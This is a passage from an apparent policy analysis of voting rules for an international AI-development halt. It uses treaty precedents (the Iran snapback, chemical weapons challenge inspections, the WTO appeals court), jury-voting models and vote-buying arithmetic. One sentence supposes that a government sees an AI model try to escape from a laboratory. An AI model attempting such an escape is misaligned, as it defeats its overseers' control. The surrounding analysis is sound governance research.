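A Council resolution needs nine votes out of fifteen and no permanent member voting against. Here the Council votes on whether to continue the sanctions relief, so a veto by any permanent member brings the sanctions back. If it voted on whether to reimpose sanctions instead, Russia or China could veto the proposal and the relief would continue. *Action initiated by three European countries on Iran's nuclear programme* (Sievers and Daws, 2020), an update to the authors' handbook on Council procedure, reports that some diplomats called the actual procedure "reversing the power of the veto". It also notes that the sanctions would return if the draft got fewer than nine votes, so the ten elected members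 mattered too.

### The votes of September 2025

France, Germany and the United Kingdom triggered the clause on 28 August 2025. Security Council Report's *Vote on a Draft Resolution to Delay the “Snapback” of UN Sanctions* (2025), a briefing by a research group that follows the Council, lists their evidence. Iran had more than 8,400 kilograms of enriched uranium, over 40 times the agreed limit, and had cut back the inspectors' monitoring. The three governments had offered to extend the deal if Iran restored inspectors' access, accounted for its most highly enriched uranium and resumed talks with Washington. They kept talking during the 30 days, and by 10 September Iran had reached an agreement with the inspectors. But the agreement had no deadlines, and nobody could have verified it before the 30 days ran out.

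South Korea, which held the presidency, submitted the required draft, and the Council voted on 19 September. According to the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution that Would Continue Iran Sanctions Relief*, Algeria, China, Pakistan and Russia voted to continue the relief, nine members voted against, and Guyana and South Korea abstained. With only four votes in favour, the draft would have failed even if no member had a veto.

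The reversed default still decided the outcome. If the three European governments had needed a resolution to reimpose sanctions, the nine states on their side would have given them exactly enough votes, but Russia or China could have vetoed it. On 26 September, Russia and China proposed a compromise that would have extended the deal and Resolution 2231 by six months. It failed by the same margin, four to nine with two abstentions, and the sanctions returned at the end of the following day.

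### Sanctions without a working committee

Russia, China and Iran had already rejected the result in a letter of 2 September, calling the European notification "null and void". They argued that the three governments had kept national sanctions on Iran, had sided with the United States after it left the deal in 2018, and had not exhausted the dispute procedure. Council members had also disagreed in August 2020 over who could use the clause. The United States tried to trigger it then, and most of the Council replied that it had lost the right by leaving the deal. Resolution 2231 gave that right to any "participant State" but did not specify who would settle disputes about which states were participants.

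Security Council Report's *June 2026 Monthly Forecast* (2026) describes two incompatible readings of the law that have divided the Council since then. Most members hold that the sanctions are back in force, along with their oversight committee and its panel of experts. Russia and China hold that Resolution 2231 expired on 18 October 2025, that the sanctions ended for good, and that the Council has no further business with Iran's nuclear programme.

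Russia and China could not cancel the sanctions, but they could stop the committee from functioning, because it decides by consensus. The committee has no chair. In April 2026 the two countries apparently opposed an American request to update the sanctions list, and they rejected the experts the UN's staff proposed for the panel.

Two votes in 2026 show how much depended on the voting rule. In March the United States convened a briefing on the committee's work, and Russia forced a vote on whether to hold it. Eleven members voted in favour, Russia and China voted against, and Pakistan and Somalia abstained. The briefing went ahead because the veto does not apply to procedural questions. On 17 September the Council voted on extending the panel's mandate for a year. Russia and China again voted against and Pakistan and Somalia again abstained, as Associated Press' *Russia and China veto US proposal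 for UN experts to keep monitoring* (2026) reported, but this time the veto applied and the proposal failed. The panel had had no members since its revival in 2025. Appointments also needed consensus, as Nichols (2026) explains in *Russia, China end mandate for independent monitoring of UN sanctions on Iran*.

Most members consider the sanctions still in effect, but no independent experts report on violations. *US pushes for new UN multilateral body to monitor Iran sanctions* (Massoud, 2026) reports that by 1 October Washington was looking for a substitute for the experts. One precedent is the monitoring team that a group of states set up after a Russian veto ended the UN's expert panel on North Korea in 2024. It is hard to say whether the snapback has restrained Iran, because Israel and the United States bombed its nuclear sites in June 2025 and went to war with it in February 2026.

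In a pause agreement, a reversed default would cover only the decision it is written for. A halt might begin automatically but have no inspectors, no budget and nobody authorised to say which training runs it covers, because each of those takes a separate vote. Drafters could reverse these defaults as well. Sievers and Daws mention that a few sanctions committees have used "negative consensus", under which a decision passes unless every member rejects it. That rule would have given the panel its experts, but it would not have made Russia or China recognise the sanctions. If the United States or China took the same attitude to an AI halt, no voting rule would make the halt work.

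### Inspections that nobody has requested

Galbraith breaks clauses like the snapback into three parts: who can use the clause, what standard they have to meet, and how long it takes to have effect. In the Iran deal, any participating state could use the snapback, its own belief was enough to meet the standard, and the clause took effect after 30 days. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which 193 states have joined, has a clause that is just as easy to use and works faster. Any member can demand a challenge inspection of any site in another member state, declared or not.

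Under Article IX of the convention, the inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the Executive Council vote within 12 hours that the request is frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the convention. The council has 41 members, so stopping an inspection takes 31 votes. Neither the accuser nor the accused can take part in the decision. If both sit on the council, 31 of the other 39 members have to vote to stop the inspection, so any nine can let it proceed by not voting.

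No state has requested a challenge inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention since it came into force in 1997. The United States has repeatedly accused Russia and Iran of violating the convention but has not requested a challenge inspection of either.

Part of the reason is that the inspection might well find nothing. The accused state gets at least 12 hours' notice before the inspectors reach the country, and it can keep them out of the site for up to another 108 hours, which gives it about five days to clean up. Once they are inside, it can cover equipment, log off computers and restrict the inspectors to a random selection of rooms, provided it makes some other effort to show that it is complying. States wanted these rules to protect legitimate military and commercial secrets, but the rules also mean that a guilty state could look innocent after an inspection. The accuser would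 then look foolish and might have given away its intelligence sources.

The accused state could also retaliate by demanding an inspection of the accuser's military bases or chemical plants. Members also have quieter options, such as asking each other for clarification or inviting inspectors onto their own territory, as Britain did after the 2018 nerve agent attack in Salisbury. The longer nobody uses challenge inspections, the more dramatic the first request will seem.

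The threat of an inspection may still have deterred some violations, but we can't tell from the record. The record does suggest that making a measure hard to block is not enough if one government has to take responsibility for starting it. The snapback suggests the same thing. Galbraith expected states to use such clauses rarely because doing so would be politically damaging, and nobody brought the sanctions back until the last few weeks before the clause expired.

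A pause agreement could tie a halt to an event, such as a defined type of serious accident, or to a technical panel's finding, so that no one would have to make an accusation. Someone would still have to decide whether the event had happened, and that decision would come under the pressure otherwise put on the vote.

Giving notice could also speed up the activity that is about to be stopped. Galbraith imagines a resolution authorising force that would lapse 60 days after a state objected, and suggests that the countries fighting might intensify their campaign to finish in time. An AI company with 30 days' notice of a halt would have a similar reason to hurry a training run. A temporary freeze on new or expanded runs during the notice period would help, but it would in effect start the halt on the day of the notification.

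### Trade rulings without judges

The World Trade Organization (WTO) applies a reversed default far more often. Under the trade agreement that preceded it, a dispute ruling took effect only if every member accepted it, so the losing government could block it. Since 1995 a ruling has taken effect unless every member, including the winner, agrees to reject it. Adoption is therefore practically automatic, and the members have never rejected a ruling this way.

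Governments that gave up the power to block rulings wanted some protection against bad ones, so they created an Appellate Body of seven judges, three of whom would hear each appeal. The judges serve four-year terms, and appointing or reappointing one requires ordinary consensus. Forethought lists the WTO among organisations that normally decide by majority, but the WTO's general voting rules do not cover these appointments.

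The United States opposed the reappointment of one judge on the WTO's Appellate Body in 2016 and has blocked all appointments since 2017, under presidents of both parties. It argues that the judges exceeded their powers and missed their deadlines. By December 2019 too few judges remained to hear a new appeal, and the last one's term ended in November 2020. Some 130 members have backed a proposal to start filling the seats, but a single objection has blocked it each time.

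This has undermined the automatic adoption of rulings too. The members cannot adopt a ruling while an appeal is pending, so a government that loses can appeal to a court with no judges and leave the case there indefinitely. Indonesia did so in December 2022 after losing a case about its ban on nickel exports, as did the United States a month later over its steel and aluminium tariffs. The European Union, China, Canada and others have agreed to use arbitration for appeals among themselves, but their agreement does not bind the United States.

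The WTO's experience is stronger evidence than Iran's, because the reversed default worked well for more than twenty years before one government found a way around it. It also shows that a state may be able to get around the rule by using a safeguard that the drafters added to make it acceptable. If a pause agreement included a court or technical panel to review halts, drafters could let its members stay on until their successors arrive, or fill empty seats by majority vote. Otherwise, one state could block new appointments and wait for the members' terms to run out.

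### A default in favour of mining

The International Seabed Authority, which regulates mining on the ocean floor beyond national waters, reverses the default, so inaction works against a pause. A company or state that wants to explore or mine an area submits a plan of work with the backing of a member government. A commission of experts reviews the plan. If it recommends approval, the 36-member Council can reject the plan only by a two-thirds majority of the members voting, including a majority in each of four groups, called chambers. If the Council doesn't act within a set period, normally 60 days, the plan counts as approved.

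Three of the chambers have only four members each: major consumers of the minerals, the states that have invested most in seabed mining, and major exporters. A majority of four is three, so any two members of one of these chambers can prevent a plan from being rejected. In principle, two large investors could get a mine approved against the votes of the other 34 members.

The rule dates from 1994 and helped bring in most of the industrial countries, which had been refusing to join an authority in which developing countries could outvote them. The United States stayed out, which Forethought attributes to the lack of weighted voting. By 2025 the Council had approved about 30 contracts for exploration and none for commercial mining, and its members had not finished writing the mining regulations. About 40 governments wanted a moratorium or a precautionary pause, but they could not stop a recommended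 plan unless they held two-thirds of the Council and a majority in every chamber.

A body for halting AI could end up with the same arrangement without anyone planning it. It would probably receive applications for exceptional training runs, and companies would ask for a deadline on decisions, since idle chips are expensive. If an application passed unless the members rejected it in time, exceptions could gradually undo even a halt that was very hard to repeal. Refusing applications by default would be safer, but then a single hostile member of a committee that required unanimity could hold up a useful medical model indefinitely.

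### Expiry dates and renewal votes

A milder way to set the default is to give a halt an expiry date, after which it lapses unless the members renew it. Members can use their vetoes to block an early end to the halt, but also to block its renewal.

The Security Council began setting expiry dates on sanctions after its experience with Iraq. The sanctions it imposed in 1990 had no end date, so lifting or easing them required a new resolution, which any permanent member could veto. The legal scholar David Caron called this a "reverse veto". The United States used its reverse veto to keep the sanctions in place for years after the Gulf War, when other members wanted to relax them. Oette (2002), in *A Decade of Sanctions against Iraq*, described the end of unlimited sanctions in the Council's recent practice. When the Council imposed sanctions on Liberia in 2001, it limited some of them to a year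 and said that any extension would depend on Liberia's compliance.

The Iran dispute shows how an expiry date changes the effect of a veto, since the same five states held vetoes over both the expert panel and the sanctions committee. The panel had a fixed term and the committee did not, as The Citizen's *UN faces contentious Iran nuclear vote ahead of General Assembly* pointed out before the vote. Russia and China wanted to be rid of both. They could end the panel's mandate with a veto, and it ended. The committee and the sanctions survived because abolishing them would have taken a resolution, which the United States, Britain or France could have vetoed.

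How much an expiry date weakens a halt depends on the vote required to renew it. If renewal requires unanimity, any member can end the halt when it expires, and governments can use the deadline to seek concessions on other matters. The European Union renews its sanctions on Russia unanimously every six months. If renewal requires a simple majority, no single member can end the halt, but a worried minority can't extend it either. The whaling moratorium and the ban on mining in Antarctica avoid the problem by staying in force until the members agree to change them.

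A treaty could also provide that when a full halt expires, a fixed cap on the size of training runs replaces it, instead of a return to unlimited development. In the five-member example, a cap with a strictness of 3.5 would become the status quo, and under unanimity nobody could weaken it. Members who disliked the full halt would gain less from letting it lapse, and the more worried members would lose less.

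### Would states join?

The obvious objection to a halt that is easy to start and hard to end is that governments would refuse to join. Galbraith's account of the Security Council supports this objection. She observes that members can be wary of passing resolutions at all because they are difficult to undo, and argues that a clause for ending a resolution early makes a hesitant permanent member more likely to accept it. She draws on Laurence Helfer, who argued that states sign treaties more readily, and accept deeper commitments, if they know they can leave.

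Nevertheless, reversed defaults evidently do not deter governments in general, since states have agreed to every one described here. The Security Council passed Resolution 2231 unanimously, so Russia and China voted for a clause that took away their power to block the return of sanctions. Nearly every country has accepted challenge inspections, and more than 160 WTO members have accepted automatic rulings.

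But the governments got safeguards in return. The snapback would expire after ten years, inspected states could hide their secrets, and states could appeal trade rulings. The measures were also much smaller than a halt. An inspection lasts a few days and a trade ruling usually concerns a few products, whereas a halt would stop work that the leading powers regard as essential to their wealth and security. So states' acceptance of these rules is only modest evidence that they would accept a halt they could not end.

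It also matters whom the default protects. The snapback reassured governments that were nervous about lifting sanctions, and the Seabed Authority's rule reassured those that wanted to mine. In both cases, the drafters favoured states that might otherwise have stayed out. In a pause agreement, those would be the states with leading AI companies, above all the United States and China, and an easy way out would reassure them more than a durable halt. These precedents make reversed defaults look feasible, but they also suggest that drafters would come under pressure to set this one in favour of development.

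Such a state would fear being stuck in a halt while a rival cheated. The drafters could address this by copying the snapback and letting a state suspend the halt on 30 days' notice if it believed another was breaking the rules. But belief is a very low standard. Galbraith notes that in Resolution 2231 it came close to giving each permanent member an ordinary veto that it could use even after the resolution had passed. She thinks the Iran deal justified this but recommends higher thresholds in most future cases, such as two permanent members acting together or a majority of the Council. Caron had earlier proposed letting a large majority of the Council end a resolution, with no permanent member able to prevent it. For AI, a finding by inspectors would be a better standard than a rival's suspicion, if inspectors could detect violations.

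A halt may be easier to end than the treaty's rules suggest, because states can usually withdraw from a treaty. Withdrawal normally releases only the state that leaves, but if that state were the United States or China, the others would have little reason to continue. Strict rules against ending a halt could therefore discourage the states that matter most from joining, while adding less to its durability than they appear to.

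A short first halt would reduce the risk of joining. Suppose a modest number of members could stop development for 90 days, but extending the halt took a larger majority. A hesitant government would know that it could not be made to stop for more than 90 days unless many others agreed that the danger was real. Supporters of a longer halt would have to win the second vote before the 90 days ended, and every member able to block the extension would know that deadline.

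## Which voting rule makes fewer mistakes about when to halt?

The members of a body that can halt AI development might all want to stop only dangerous development but disagree about the evidence. They can then make the mistake of halting safe development or of failing to halt dangerous development in time. Requiring more votes to halt development makes needless halts rarer but missed dangers more common.

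### Ten members and a warning

Suppose ten members each judge independently whether a new kind of system is dangerous, and vote accordingly. Each member has an 80% chance of recognising a dangerous system and a 5% chance of raising a false alarm about a safe one. If a halt takes *k* votes, the chance that a real danger leads to a halt is the sum of C(10, *j*) × 0.8^*j* × 0.2^(10 − *j*) for every *j* from *k* to 10, where C(10, *j*) is the number of ways to pick *j* members out of ten. Replacing 0.8 with 0.05 and 0.2 with 0.95 gives the chance of a false halt.

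| Votes needed to halt | Real dangers missed | False halts when there is no danger |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00001% | 40% |
| 2 | 0.0004% | 9% |
| 3 | 0.008% | 1.2% |
| 4 | 0.09% | 0.1% |
| 5 | 0.6% | 0.006% |
| 6 | 3% | Under 0.001% |
| 7 | 12% | Under 0.001% |
| 10 | 89% | Practically never |

A unanimity rule does badly even though each member is fairly reliable, because all ten recognise the same danger only 11% of the time. A seven-vote rule catches 88% of real dangers and produces a false halt in about one in 12 million harmless cases, which is more protection against false halts than anyone needs. A four-vote rule would miss fewer than one danger in a thousand and falsely halt about one harmless case in a thousand. The best threshold is below half because these members are more likely to miss a real danger than to see one in a harmless case, so a vote to halt is stronger evidence of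 danger than the lack of one is of safety.

False halts also matter more if real dangers are rare. Suppose one review in twenty concerns a real danger. If any single member could order a halt, 88% of halts would be needless, and governments would probably soon stop obeying them. If a halt required three votes, 18% would be needless.

The same arithmetic applies to ending a halt. If all ten members must agree to end it, there is a 40% chance that at least one still sees a danger that has passed. But they would end it too early only if all ten missed a danger that remained.

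### Members who share their mistakes

These figures depend heavily on the members judging independently, which real members would not do. They would read many of the same test results, often from the company that built the system, and their advisers might use the same AI models to interpret those results. They would also rely on the same immature science. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), one of the draft treaties, argues for stopping early because the field has no reliable way to predict when systems will develop dangerous capabilities.

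If all ten members believed one report with the same error rates, the body would miss 20% of dangers and halt 5% of harmless projects under any voting rule. More realistically, suppose one danger in ten leaves no trace in the shared evidence, so everyone misses it. The members judge the other nine independently, and each still misses 20% of all dangers. The four-vote rule then misses 10% of dangers, up from 0.09%. The seven-vote rule still misses about 12%, and requiring unanimity misses 72%, down from 89%.

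Shared false alarms have a similar effect. If 2% of harmless systems alarmed every member, the seven-vote rule would halt 2% of harmless systems, and a rule letting any one member halt would halt 28% instead of 40%. Shared mistakes make the rules' error rates more alike, and no threshold can remove these mistakes. Separate testing teams with their own access to the systems might reduce errors more than a better threshold would.

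Shared interests can matter as much as shared evidence. Suppose two of the ten members would lose so much from a halt that they always vote against one. If seven votes are required, they must come from the other eight members, and the body catches 50% of real dangers, down from 88%. It still catches 99% if only four votes are required, but it never halts anything if the vote must be unanimous.

### The unilateralist's curse

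The 40% rate of false halts is an example of the unilateralist's curse. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) illustrates the curse with climate engineering. Twenty countries can each cool the planet by releasing sulphate particles into the air. Nineteen decide against it, but one thinks the benefits outweigh the harms and goes ahead. This can happen even if no country is selfish or biased, because the most optimistic country decides for everyone, and the highest of many estimates is usually too high.

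If each of *N* agents has a probability *p* of wrongly thinking a harmful action worthwhile, the chance that at least one acts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*. In the model Bostrom and colleagues use, each agent's estimate is the action's true value plus a random error. If the true value is below zero by one standard deviation of that error, *p* is 16%, and the chance that at least one agent acts is about 50% with four agents and 82% with ten.

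The reverse problem arises when any one member can block a good decision. In Norse mythology, the goddess of the underworld agreed to release the god Baldr if everything in the world wept for him, but a single giantess refused. Bostrom and colleagues give vetoes in the UN Security Council as a modern example. They accept that many vetoes reflect national interests but think others may reflect honest disagreement about the common good. With *N* = 10, the same formula gives the 40% of harmless projects halted when one vote is enough (*p* = 0.05) and the 89% of dangers missed under unanimity (*p* = 0.2).

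Without a pause agreement, the unilateralist's curse applies to AI development itself, since the developer most optimistic about safety can go ahead alone. A treaty that required unanimity for every halt would do little to change this, because the most optimistic member could still block a halt.

Bostrom and colleagues suggest majority voting as one remedy. It follows the middle estimate, so a single extreme view has little effect, and it reduces bias as long as the members' biases are at least partly independent. When someone can act alone, they suggest asking whether the action would still look worthwhile if everyone else had judged it a mistake. A government about to cast a lone veto could ask the same question. In one version of their model, where the true value and the errors both have a standard deviation of 1, two agents do best to act only when their own estimate is above 0.54, and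 four agents only when it is above 1.

They also see a problem with giving a vote only to countries that are able to act. Some may be unable to act because they thought the project unwise and never developed the means. A vote among only the states with leading AI companies could therefore be skewed towards development.

The main objection is that past progress often came from mavericks whom most of their contemporaries opposed. Bostrom and colleagues concede this, but answer that people may remember the successes better than the failures. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, an online essay, makes the concession the centre of its case against them. For a halting body, the maverick could be a government that correctly sees a danger before anyone else does. This is a good reason to let one member force an investigation or an urgent meeting, but a weaker reason to let it order a halt.

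### When members allow for each other's votes

So far we have assumed that every member votes honestly on its own evidence. In *Convicting the Innocent*, Feddersen and Pesendorfer (1998) showed that a rational juror may not do this. If conviction requires a unanimous vote, one juror's vote changes the outcome only when all the others vote guilty. A juror with doubts may then conclude that the others must have seen strong evidence, and vote guilty too.

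The same thing could happen with the ten members under unanimity. A member who sees no danger knows that its vote matters only if the other nine vote for a halt. If those nine are voting honestly, each of their votes multiplies the odds of danger by 16 (0.8 ÷ 0.05), while its own lack of alarm divides them by only 4.75 (0.95 ÷ 0.2). It should therefore vote for the halt too. But if every member reasons this way, a vote for a halt is no longer strong evidence of danger.

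The members settle at a point where those who see no danger are indifferent between voting for and against a halt. If danger and safety are equally likely and both errors are equally bad, these members vote for a halt about 80% of the time. The body then misses 34% of dangers and halts 12% of harmless projects. It misses fewer dangers than it would with honest voting, but states that insisted on unanimity to prevent needless halts would lose much of that protection. Under the seven-vote rule, the same calculation gives about 5% missed dangers and 1% false halts. Under the four-vote rule, members do best by voting honestly, so the figures in the table still apply.

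Feddersen and Pesendorfer found that unanimity can produce high rates of both errors and that a larger jury may convict more innocent people. In their model, each juror received only one of two signals, guilty or innocent. In *A Bayesian Model of Voting in Juries*, Duggan and Martinelli (1998) allowed evidence of any strength and reached a similar result. As the jury grows, the chance of a mistake approaches zero under every rule that requires a fixed fraction of the votes, except unanimity.

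But real jurors talk before they vote. *In Defense of Unanimous Jury Verdicts* (Coughlan 1997) adds limited discussion to the model and, separately, the possibility of a mistrial. In each case, Coughlan found conditions under which jurors vote honestly and unanimity produces fewer errors than any other rule. Duggan and Martinelli agree that in the two-signal model, one non-binding straw vote is enough for jurors to share everything they know.

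Diplomats would certainly talk, so the jury models probably overstate the problem with unanimity. But the straw vote works only if the voters roughly agree on how bad each error is. A government that fears falling behind a rival more than it fears an accident could play down its evidence of danger in the discussion as well as in the vote.

### An ordinary no vote alongside the veto

Under unanimity, a member with mild doubts has to hide them or block the proposal. Bouton, Llorente-Saguer and Malherbe (2018), in *Get Rid of Unanimity Rule*, argue for letting each member vote for a proposal, vote against it or veto it. The proposal passes if a majority is in favour and nobody vetoes it. Every member can still block any proposal, but can also express doubt without blocking it.

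Research shows that majority rule with a veto is better than the usual unanimity rules when members share a goal and have different information. In the ten-member example, if everyone voted honestly and saved the veto for exceptional evidence, six votes would normally decide, and the body would catch 97% of real dangers. A government that opposed halts for reasons of its own would veto under either rule, so majority rule with a veto would not help there.

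A veto is useful in this model when one member's evidence can outweigh everyone else's. That seems more likely for evidence of danger than for evidence of safety. A government might have seen a model try to escape from one of its laboratories and be unwilling to reveal the details. It is harder to imagine secret evidence that would prove a system safe. So if the aim is to use members' information well, the case for a veto over ending a halt is stronger than the case for a veto over starting one.

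### Student juries

Guarnaschelli, McKelvey and Palfrey began testing these models in *An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules* (2000), with groups of three or six voting by majority or unanimity. Under unanimity, many participants voted against their own evidence, as the theory predicts, and this made their groups more accurate than honest voting would have. But groups made the equivalent of a wrongful conviction less often under unanimity than under majority rule, the opposite of what Feddersen and Pesendorfer had predicted.

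In *Unanimous Rules in the Laboratory* (2016), Bouton, Llorente-Saguer and Malherbe ran a larger experiment comparing unanimity with majority rule plus a veto. They held 48 sessions at the University of Bonn, each with 18 students who played 50 rounds in groups of nine. In each round, a computer secretly chose a red or a blue jar and showed each student one ball drawn from it. The students then voted, without talking, on which jar it was. Red was the status quo, so under unanimity the group chose blue only if all nine voted for it. Everyone in the group earned 100 points if the group chose the right jar and 10 if it chose the wrong one.

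In the main version, 70% of the balls in each jar matched its colour. In the extreme version, the blue jar was 99% blue and the red jar only 30% red, so a single red ball was enough to show that the group should choose red. The table gives the share of wrong decisions in the last 25 rounds.

| Rule | Main version | Extreme version |
|---|---|---|
| Majority with a veto | 12.7% | 13.3% |
| Unanimity | 38.3% | 10.0% |
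| Simple majority | 12.3% | 29.3% |

In the main version, a group that used the evidence perfectly would still have made mistakes 9.9% of the time, so majority rule with a veto came close to the best possible result. Unanimity failed mostly because groups kept red when they should have changed to blue. Bouton and colleagues estimate that a unanimity group chose correctly only 4% of the time when five of the nine balls were blue.

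Students holding a red ball blocked the change 47% of the time under unanimity, twice as often as the theory predicted. When they could cast an ordinary vote for red, they used the veto only 2% of the time. In the extreme version, where one student's evidence could be decisive, simple majority did much worse than the other two rules, which did not differ from each other by a statistically significant amount.

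The experiments are good evidence that people will use a mild no vote if they have one, and that groups decide better as a result. They are much weaker evidence of how often states would be wrong. The students shared a goal, knew exactly how reliable their evidence was and could learn from 50 rounds of feedback. Governments have rival interests and months to negotiate, and they may face only one such decision. Bouton and colleagues also cite an experiment by Jacob Goeree and Leeat Yariv in which letting people talk first greatly reduced the effect of the voting rule. Among states, the temptation to veto for private gain could easily outweigh the improvement seen in Bonn.

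### Which mistake is worse?

The calculations for strategic voters treated the two errors as equally bad. Many supporters of a pause would object that members can lift a needless halt, but nobody can undo a catastrophe. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) describes the stakes for governments considering a treaty to halt work towards superintelligence. If they wrongly decline to sign and development continues, the result could be human extinction. If they wrongly halt, they give up economic, military, scientific and medical benefits, and may fall behind countries that stay out.

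Such a large difference in the stakes favours a low threshold for starting a halt, though not necessarily one so low that a single member can order it. Suppose again that one review in twenty concerns a real danger and that the ten members judge independently. The best threshold is five votes if both errors are equally bad, four if a missed danger is 100 times as bad as a false halt, and three if it is 1,000 times as bad. A threshold of one vote is best only if a missed danger is more than a million times as bad. Some people would accept that ratio for extinction. But the calculation leaves out the possibility that a body whose halts were mostly needless might lose its members before the real danger arrived.

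It also treats every halt as equally easy to undo, which is reasonable only for short ones. Lifting a halt doesn't help patients who died while it delayed a treatment, and a country that loses its lead may never recover it. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models a race between a leading AI developer and a follower six months behind. In its main scenario, a leader that pauses alone has about 12 months before the follower overtakes it, and the chance of a global catastrophe is 29%. If both comply with a pause, the chance is 6.7% after 24 months and 2.3% after 36.

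So in this model a longer halt is safer if the rivals comply. The exact percentages deserve little weight, because they depend on how fast AI is assumed to advance. Doubling the time it takes to advance at full speed, from 18 months to 36, raises the risk after the same two mutual pauses to 26% and 10%.

Halts also become harder to enforce the longer they last. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* estimates that if algorithms keep improving, the smallest chip cluster inspectors need to monitor shrinks by a factor of three each year. After five years, they would have to monitor clusters less than a two-hundredth of the original size. The draft agreement would restrict research to slow this down, which is another drawback. The paper also advises leaders to weigh the risks and benefits of different lengths of pause.

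One way to act on that advice is the short first halt from the previous section, which takes more votes to extend than to start. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) proposes something similar for a single national project to build highly capable AI. Any staff member who feared an imminent and extreme risk could trigger a first halt, and longer pauses would need approval from more senior people.

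If the ten-member body needed three votes to start a 90-day halt and six to extend it, about 1% of harmless projects would be halted, and nearly all of those halts would end after 90 days. About 3% of halts on dangerous projects would also lapse if each member made a fresh judgment no more accurate than their first. That share would fall to 0.2% if the 90 days of investigation raised each member's chance of recognising a danger from 80% to 90%.

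The same proposal recommends simple majorities for reversible decisions and larger ones for decisions that may be irreversible. That suggests requiring a large majority to resume training, since a catastrophe would be permanent. But a halt that lasts for years also has permanent effects, so its opponents could use the same principle to demand a large majority for every extension. If neither side has that majority, whether the halt continues depends on the treaty's default.

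## How easily could a veto be bought, pressured or captured?

In one of the earlier examples, two of ten members always voted against a halt because they had much to lose from it. A company or a foreign government could get the same result by paying or threatening members that would otherwise vote in favour. How hard this would be depends largely on the voting rule, which determines how many members it would need to sway.

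### The price of blocking and the price of passing

If a decision in a body of *n* members takes *q* votes, a buyer needs the *q* cheapest members to pass it and the *n* − *q* + 1 cheapest to block it. Each extra vote the rule requires adds one member to the first group and removes one from the second, so passing a decision becomes more expensive and blocking it becomes cheaper.

Suppose a body has fifteen members, and buying a vote would cost $10 million for the cheapest member, $20 million for the next, and so on up to $150 million. In practice, a member might be offered a loan, a trade concession or the withdrawal of a threat.

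| Votes needed | Members to buy to block | Cost of blocking | Members to buy to pass | Cost of passing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 8 | $360 million | 8 | $360 million |
| 10 | 6 | $210 million | 10 | $550 million |
| 12 | 4 | $100 million | 12 | $780 million |
| 15 | 1 | $10 million | 15 | $1,200 million |

These costs assume that every member initially opposes the buyer. Usually some members already agree with it, so it only has to buy the remaining votes it needs. If eleven members favour a halt and ten votes are needed to impose one, a buyer can block it by turning two of them.

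A company that wants development to continue would first try to block the halt and, if that failed, try to get it lifted. Requiring unanimity for both decisions would make a halt cheap to prevent and very expensive to lift. If the halt had an expiry date and ten votes were needed, the company could block the renewal for $210 million instead of paying $550 million for a repeal.

Some buyers would want to use a veto to halt training. If exceptional training runs needed a committee's unanimous approval, a company could stop a competitor's run by winning over one member. A veto holder can also demand something in return for its consent, as Hungary's government did in the European Union when it wanted frozen funds released.

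### If one member in twenty is captured

Suppose each veto holder has a 5% chance of being under someone else's control, independently of the others. Under the formula for the unilateralist's curse, the chance of at least one captured veto is then 10% with two veto holders, 23% with five, 54% with fifteen and 75% with twenty-seven, the number of EU member states.

If a decision needs ten votes out of fifteen, six captured members can block it, and the chance of that many being captured is about 0.005%, or one in 19,000. Enlarging the body to twenty-seven members, with eighteen votes needed, raises the blocking minority to ten and lowers the chance of its capture to about 0.00004%. Under unanimity, the same enlargement raises the chance of a captured veto.

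The 5% is only an illustration, since nobody has measured the real figure. Assuming that members are captured independently is a bigger problem, because one rich buyer can approach many members at once. Suppose such a buyer is active 10% of the time, and each member has a 41% chance of being captured then and a 1% chance the rest of the time. The average is still 5%, but the chance that at least six of fifteen members are captured rises from 0.005% to 6%, while the chance that at least one is captured falls from 54% to 23%.

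Unanimity is still easier to exploit, but by a factor of less than four instead of about 10,000. A buyer that could afford any six members would succeed whenever it tried, so the risk under a qualified majority is roughly the chance that such a buyer exists and cares enough about the vote to try.

### When two buyers compete

A buyer may also have to stop a rival from winning over the members it has paid. *Buying Supermajorities* (Groseclose and Snyder, 1996) models two buyers who make offers in turn, with the losing side always getting a last chance to win members back. It shows that buying more votes than the rule requires can then be cheaper than buying just enough.

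Suppose five members will vote against a halt unless someone pays them, and a halt takes three votes. A state wants the halt and expects a company to spend up to $12 million to stop it. If the state buys three members, the company only has to win back one, so the state must pay each of them $12 million, or $36 million in total. If the state buys four, the company has to win back two, so $6 million each is enough, or $24 million. If the state buys all five, the company has to win back three, so $4 million each is enough, or $20 million. Under unanimity the state can't buy any spare votes, so it has to pay all five members $12 million each, or $60 million.

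Uncertainty has a similar effect even with one buyer. Louis-Sidois and Musolff (2024), in *Buying voters with uncertain instrumental preferences*, studied a buyer who doesn't know how much each member dislikes a proposal. To be sure of passing it when everyone votes at the same time, the buyer has to bribe at least 50% more members than the rule requires, or at least fifteen members if ten votes are needed.

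### Winning a vote for pennies

Buyers may sometimes pay far less than the table suggests. *Bribing Voters* (Dal Bó, working paper 2004, journal article 2007) gives the example of three neighbours who jointly own a green space. A developer offers a very low price for the land and plans to cover it with houses. All three would hate this, and the sale needs two of their votes.

The developer promises each neighbour a penny for voting yes, plus full compensation if that vote turns out to be decisive. If the other two neighbours split, the compensation covers the third one's loss. If they vote the same way, the third vote can't change the result, and voting yes earns a penny. All three therefore vote yes. The sale would still have passed if any one of them had voted no, so the developer owes no compensation and pays three pennies in total.

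If a body needs ten of its fifteen members to vote for a halt, a company could offer every member a token sum for voting no, plus full compensation if that member's vote was the one that blocked the halt. All fifteen would vote no, even if all of them wanted the halt. Talking beforehand would not prevent this unless they could make binding agreements with each other.

Requiring unanimity defeats the scheme if the buyer wants to pass a proposal, because every yes vote is then decisive and the buyer has to compensate all fifteen members. It doesn't help if the buyer wants to block a proposal. A single no vote is then enough, so if all fifteen members vote no, none of their votes is decisive and the buyer owes them nothing. Unanimity would therefore protect an existing halt from a buyer who wants to lift it, but it would not protect a proposal to start a halt from a buyer who wants to block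 it.

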